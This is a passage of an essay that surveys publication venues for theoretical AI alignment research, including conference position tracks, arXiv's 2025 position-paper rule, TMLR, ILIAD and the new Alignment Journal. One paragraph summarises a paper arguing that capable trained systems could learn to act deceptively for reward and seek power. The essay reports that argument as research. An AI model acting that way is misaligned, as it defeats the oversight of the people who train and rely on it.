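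But the paper would probably have struggled in the main track. Its forecasts rest on 15 data points and were not tested on unseen models, and the authors say they are not trying to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They want to persuade people to trust exponential forecasts less, which only requires showing that a reasonable alternative fits the same data. This position is legitimate, and the later results do not refute it, but it is much weaker than the claim in the title.

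Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed another possible venue for such work in "Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a 'Refutations and Critiques' Track". They argue that conferences publish flawed papers but have no official way to correct them, so critics post on social media or publish in venues that few people read. Main-track reviewers of a critique may not care about the paper it criticizes, or may have ties to that paper's authors.

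The proposed track would accept more than failed replications. One of the proposal's examples is research on "model collapse", which predicted that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on text written by earlier models. Critics accepted that this followed from the assumptions, but pointed out that some studies had trained each model only on its predecessor's output. Models trained on a realistic mixture of old and new data declined little or not at all.

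Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant. Researchers whose work was critiqued could take part in the review, and the conference would link the two papers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the track might attract petty or hostile submissions, and that critiques can be wrong too. In one case they describe, researchers who had challenged a defence against manipulated inputs later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

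METR's participation would have helped in this case, because METR could have told reviewers about the missing Opus 4.5 result and the unfair comparison of errors before ICML made a decision. The sigmoid fit would suit such a track well, since it directly challenges a claim METR had made. The two-ability model would be less suitable because it is a new hypothesis about AI progress and needs its own evidence.

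A link between papers would also help after publication. The abstract on ICML's page still describes the midpoint as already past in METR's "current data", and the page doesn't show how the next models scored.

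## Where theoretical alignment papers can be published

The paper by Ge and colleagues uses a theorem to support an argument about how far to trust forecasts. Much theoretical alignment work makes no such argument. It consists mainly of theorems, definitions, research agendas and arguments about risk, and the position tracks' rules treat these very differently.

### How each kind of work fits the rules

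A paper that only proves a theorem does not fit a position paper track. ICML directs technical research that advocates no position to its main track, and NeurIPS may reject a position paper submission that clearly meets another track's criteria.

Take a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to score well on that prediction. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority preference goes round in a circle. The standard preference model gives each answer a score *r* and puts the chance that a rater picks A over B at

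1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

The scores that best fit these votes are all equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one each time. Nobody could tell from the scores that the raters had disagreed in this way.

A paper proving a general result about when such disagreements disappear would belong in the main track. If it also argued that developers should publish the rule they use to combine raters' preferences, it would have a position, but reviewers might be unsure whether to judge the proof or the recommendation. It would probably be better to send the theorem to the main track and cite it later in a position paper.

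In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, can help developers decide what to do when people give conflicting feedback, whether by comparing answers or by writing general principles for a model to follow. They could rely on existing theorems, as the field's best-known impossibility results are decades old. The paper drew on discussions at a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, the month ICML announced its first position track. It suited the new track well because it recommends a direction for the field.

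Papers that propose definitions are harder to publish. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model could serve people with different values. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the range of reasonable answers. A "steerably pluralistic" model can answer from a particular perspective on request. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives answers in the same proportions as some population, so if 60% of those people would answer yes to a question, the model answers yes 60% of the time. These definitions can conflict. A model that always sets out both sides meets the first definition but not the third, because it never answers yes or no.

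ICML also accepted "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" for its 2024 position track. Sorensen and colleagues used their definitions of pluralism to argue that current alignment techniques may be fundamentally limited and that the field needs more research on pluralism. They cited evidence from their own experiments and other work that standard training can make models less distributionally pluralistic. Without this argument, the paper would have had no clear position. Its title would break ICML's later rule that titles must state the position.

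Position paper tracks are difficult for researchers who want to define terms such as "agent" or "goal". A definition may prove useful only after others have used it for years. To submit one to a position track now, a researcher needs to argue for a claim such as "researchers should stop treating a model's reward as its goal". Reviewers would then spend much of their time on that claim, and the definition might get one page out of eight.

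Research agendas fit position paper tracks best because they are already proposals for what the field should do. However, NeurIPS excludes literature reviews, so an agenda that is mostly about earlier work may be excluded. NeurIPS also expects authors to be able to state their central claim in fewer than three sentences, so a list of twelve open problems needs a reason for pursuing those twelve together.

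*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, an agenda by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in May 2024. It argues that researchers should aim for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and it proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows, the specification might limit blackouts, and the verifier would have to bound the probability of exceeding that limit. The grid could still fail despite a valid proof if the world model left out storms.

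Timing probably had a large effect on where this paper appeared. By May 2024, ICML had stopped taking submissions for the year and NeurIPS had no position track, so the next deadline for position papers was in January 2025. Having a well-known author doesn't explain why only the social choice paper went into the proceedings, because Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers.

Arguments about risk can also fit a position track if they lead to a recommendation. But Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann published one of the best-known examples, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, in the main track of ICLR 2024. They argue that very capable systems trained with today's methods could learn to act deceptively to earn higher rewards, acquire goals that carry over to situations outside their training, and seek power to achieve those goals. They had submitted the paper by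 September 2023, about three months before ICML announced its position track, so they had no such track to choose.

The paper ties each step of its argument to published findings about deep learning, which gave main-track reviewers something familiar to check. Its acceptance, like that of Wagstaff's 2012 paper, shows that a main track can accept work that rests mainly on argument, but not how often this happens. ICML's 2026 position track would have required a title that stated a position, and it would have been wise to add a section on who should do what about the danger.

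### arXiv's rule on position papers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* could reach readers without a conference because its authors could post it on arXiv, the preprint site that most machine learning researchers use. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that computer science position papers and review articles must pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to the site. Submissions must include documentation of this, and according to 404 Media, arXiv warned that papers without it are likely to be rejected.

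Acceptance by a conference's position track should satisfy arXiv's rule. Acceptance by a workshop generally does not, because arXiv considers workshop review less rigorous. A paper also does not qualify if it is still under review, or if the chairs rejected it despite good scores.

arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement. According to The Decoder, its official list of accepted content had never included either type of paper, but moderators had let some through at their discretion. They could no longer keep up. Language models had made such papers easy to produce, and arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. That is much better evidence about review articles than about position papers. But the large amount of AI-written text that the NeurIPS chairs found in 2026 suggests that arXiv was right to expect a problem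 with both.

The rule does not affect papers that prove theorems, which are ordinary research articles, and it still allows research on the social effects of technology. It most affects research agendas and arguments about risk. Moderators have to decide what counts as a position paper, and they could reasonably disagree about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the paper by Ngo and colleagues, which reviews evidence, argues for a view and makes predictions.

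Before the rule, acceptance by a position track gave a credential to a paper that was often already public. Now acceptance may also determine whether the paper can appear on arXiv. If NeurIPS rejected a position paper submitted in May 2026, the author would have to submit it to ICML and wait for decisions the following spring. The paper could be off arXiv for about a year, even if ICML accepted it.

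Many papers would be delayed longer. If each track accepted a quarter of its submissions and the two decisions were independent, 56% of the papers (0.75²) would still have no acceptance to show arXiv after both attempts. The share would be higher if reviewers at both conferences tended to reject the same papers, which is likely.

Authors can still post their work elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to deposit such papers there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easier to cite. Independent alignment researchers have no university repository, but they can use a personal website or the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post and comment on each other's work. Authors who post elsewhere mainly lose visibility and standing. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, one commentator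 argued that in fields such as AI, having a complete paper on arXiv can confer status.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since volunteer moderators cannot assess the quality of every argument. But it is harder on newcomers than on well-known authors, who can publish a risk argument on a blog and expect people to read it. Newcomers now depend more on a few anonymous reviewers.

### Other venues in 2026

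The main tracks are still the natural place for a new theorem about alignment, though a specialised conference may be better if the proof is long. The *Submission instructions* for the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference set no page limit and ask for complete proofs, but reviewers need not read past page 12. The submission deadline for the next conference is 12 October 2026.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts submissions all year. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A correct theorem can meet that standard even if it interests only a few people. A research agenda is harder to publish there because claims about what the field should work on next are difficult to support convincingly, and a paper that makes a more modest claim may no longer be an agenda.

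The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a conference with a track for alignment. In the proceedings, AAAI (2025) calls it a technical track and AAAI (2026) calls it a special track. The first paper in the 2025 section presents SafeInfer, a method for making a language model safer while it generates text, and the first in the 2026 section presents AURA, another alignment technique. Two titles are too few to characterise the track, but "alignment" often means a training or control method, as it does in these papers, so a theorist should check the track's contents before assuming that it has suitable reviewers.

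ILIAD, a conference on alignment with a mathematical focus, is much closer to this kind of work. It first met in the summer of 2024, and its announcement for the third meeting describes a gathering of more than 100 people planned for 3 to 7 August 2026 in Berkeley. Participants propose and lead many of the sessions. ILIAD also created a proceedings to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia. The first issue had nine workshop papers, and the organisers opened a second issue alongside the August 2025 conference.

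The ILIAD proceedings are unusually open to papers about definitions. In the discussion of Gietelink Oldenziel's *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organisers said they would love a paper that collected and compared definitions of "agent" from academic literature and the Alignment Forum. They would judge it by whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than existing work. ICML would require the same paper to argue a position, and NeurIPS might reject it as a literature review.

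People connected with ILIAD are also setting up the Alignment Journal, which has the same parent organisation. Its senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. When the journal announced its board, it was taking papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It is unconfirmed whether open submissions have begun, and the journal doesn't yet have a record of published papers to judge.

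The editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". These include theorems, formal frameworks and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They also want negative results, such as counterexamples to claimed guarantees and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why the attempt failed. Conferences seldom reward reports of failed attempts, although one could save another researcher months.

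The journal will judge papers on correctness, insight and value. To meet the value criterion, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The journal will desk-reject agendas and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The editors are unlikely to review governance work for now, so the safe harbour proposal would probably be out of scope. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* would have a better chance, because it sets out a framework as well as a programme of work.

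| | Position tracks | Main tracks | TMLR | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Only in support of a recommendation | Yes, if new | Yes | Yes, including impossibility results |
| Definition or conceptual analysis | Only with a claim about what the field should do | Difficult without a result | Possible, if the paper supports its claims well | Yes, if it improves understanding |
| Research agenda | Yes | Rarely | Difficult | Only with a strong technical or conceptual contribution |
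| Argument about risk | Yes, with a recommendation | Occasionally | Possible, if the claims are modest | Yes, if precise enough to be wrong |

Philosophers can also submit to a new journal that charges authors nothing. LMU Munich's announcement, *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026), lists decision theory, formal ethics and the philosophy of AI among the journal's subjects. Its reviewers might be better prepared than ICML's to assess a paper on what it means for an agent to have a goal, but fewer of the people who build AI systems would see the paper there.

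### The position tracks as a home for theory

A formal venue for theoretical alignment work would need a permanent record, reviewers who know the subject, criteria stable enough to plan around, publications that count towards a researcher's career, and a way for others to respond.

The position tracks' greatest strength is that they give papers a permanent, citable record. ICML, for example, published the social choice paper on pages 9346 to 9360 of its 2024 proceedings. Even after a conference has published a paper, the Alignment Journal will consider an expanded version if it adds something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Researchers could therefore argue for a research direction at ICML, spend a year proving something about it, and submit the longer paper to the journal. Adding proofs that they had left out of the conference version would not be enough.

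Finding qualified reviewers is much harder. The Alignment Journal's founders, explaining why the field needs a new venue, criticise machine learning conferences for reviewers who are "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They also think the conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities and often fail to support work outside conventional computer science. The founders are criticising the conferences in general and have a new journal to promote, but their complaint about reviewers also applies to the position tracks.

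In 2026, ICML had 576 reviewers for 743 position paper submissions, on topics from copyright to medical AI. If work on alignment theory and agendas made up the same share of these submissions as it did of the papers accepted in 2025, there were about 26 such submissions. At three reviews each, they needed about 78 reviews from people able to judge them. ICML has not published its reviewers' fields, so it is impossible to say whether it had enough qualified reviewers.

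In 2026, NeurIPS began letting authors name the disciplines and methods behind their paper. This helps the chairs choose reviewers, but a label such as "decision theory" is useful only if someone in the reviewer pool knows the subject. NeurIPS also welcomed methods from other disciplines "without restriction", which partly answers the founders' complaint about conventional computer science.

The journal plans to let researchers nominate themselves to review particular papers and to pay them for it. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, and extra for speed. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders tried a simpler version for ILIAD's proceedings, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer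 later questions.

Because the field is small, the people best able to review a paper on agent foundations may be the author's friends, colleagues or rivals, and money doesn't solve that problem. The journal also plans to tell reviewers who the author is. These reviewers may share assumptions that a machine learning researcher from outside the field would question, such as unlimited computing power in a proof. That question might miss the point of the proof, or it might identify why nobody can use the result.

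The best argument for sending theory to a general conference is that it gives authors some practice at connecting their work to empirical machine learning. At FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed how to make theoretical alignment work more useful to empirical machine learning researchers, and argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from empirical work. He was not talking about position tracks, but an author who submits to ICML's track has to explain an agenda to its reviewers and say who should act on it. Otherwise, the researchers who favour the tracks have mostly shown it by submitting to them. Vincent Conitzer, for instance, published the social choice paper through ICML and now also sits on the Alignment Journal's advisory board.

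The tracks' criteria are unstable. An agenda meant for a few dozen specialists was at a disadvantage at NeurIPS in 2025 but welcome there a year later, and ICML has revised its rules every year. Many of these changes were improvements, but a theorist may spend two years on an agenda, and a paper that suited the track at the start may no longer suit it at the end. The Alignment Journal's scope is also provisional, and its funding beyond the first year will depend partly on donors, so theorists can't yet count on it to be much more stable.

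Position paper tracks offer better career credit than workshops, at least in principle, because they give authors a formal publication to show an employer, which the journal's founders point out that workshops do not. It is unclear whether hiring committees value position papers as much as other conference papers. Committees can recognize a position paper by the word "Position" at the start of its title, but nobody seems to have measured how they react. An unknown journal's name carries no stigma, but it also lacks the prestige of the machine learning conferences, which the founders hope to match.

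Researchers also have no reliable way to respond to a position paper once a conference has published it. The track for critiques proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues would help fill this gap. ICML's 2026 call suggests that authors read the previous year's position papers and offer an alternative to one of them. But a reply to a July 2025 paper would not have reached the conference until July 2026, and reviewers would have judged it as a new position, without having to consult the original authors.

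A critic can reply to an Alignment Forum post the same afternoon, but only the most popular posts tend to get close expert attention, so a flawed definition in an obscure post may go unchallenged for years. The Alignment Journal plans to publish a short "reviewer abstract" with each paper, in which a reviewer describes its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. This would be especially helpful for a theoretical agenda, because a reader could learn from the first page which assumption an expert found hardest to believe.
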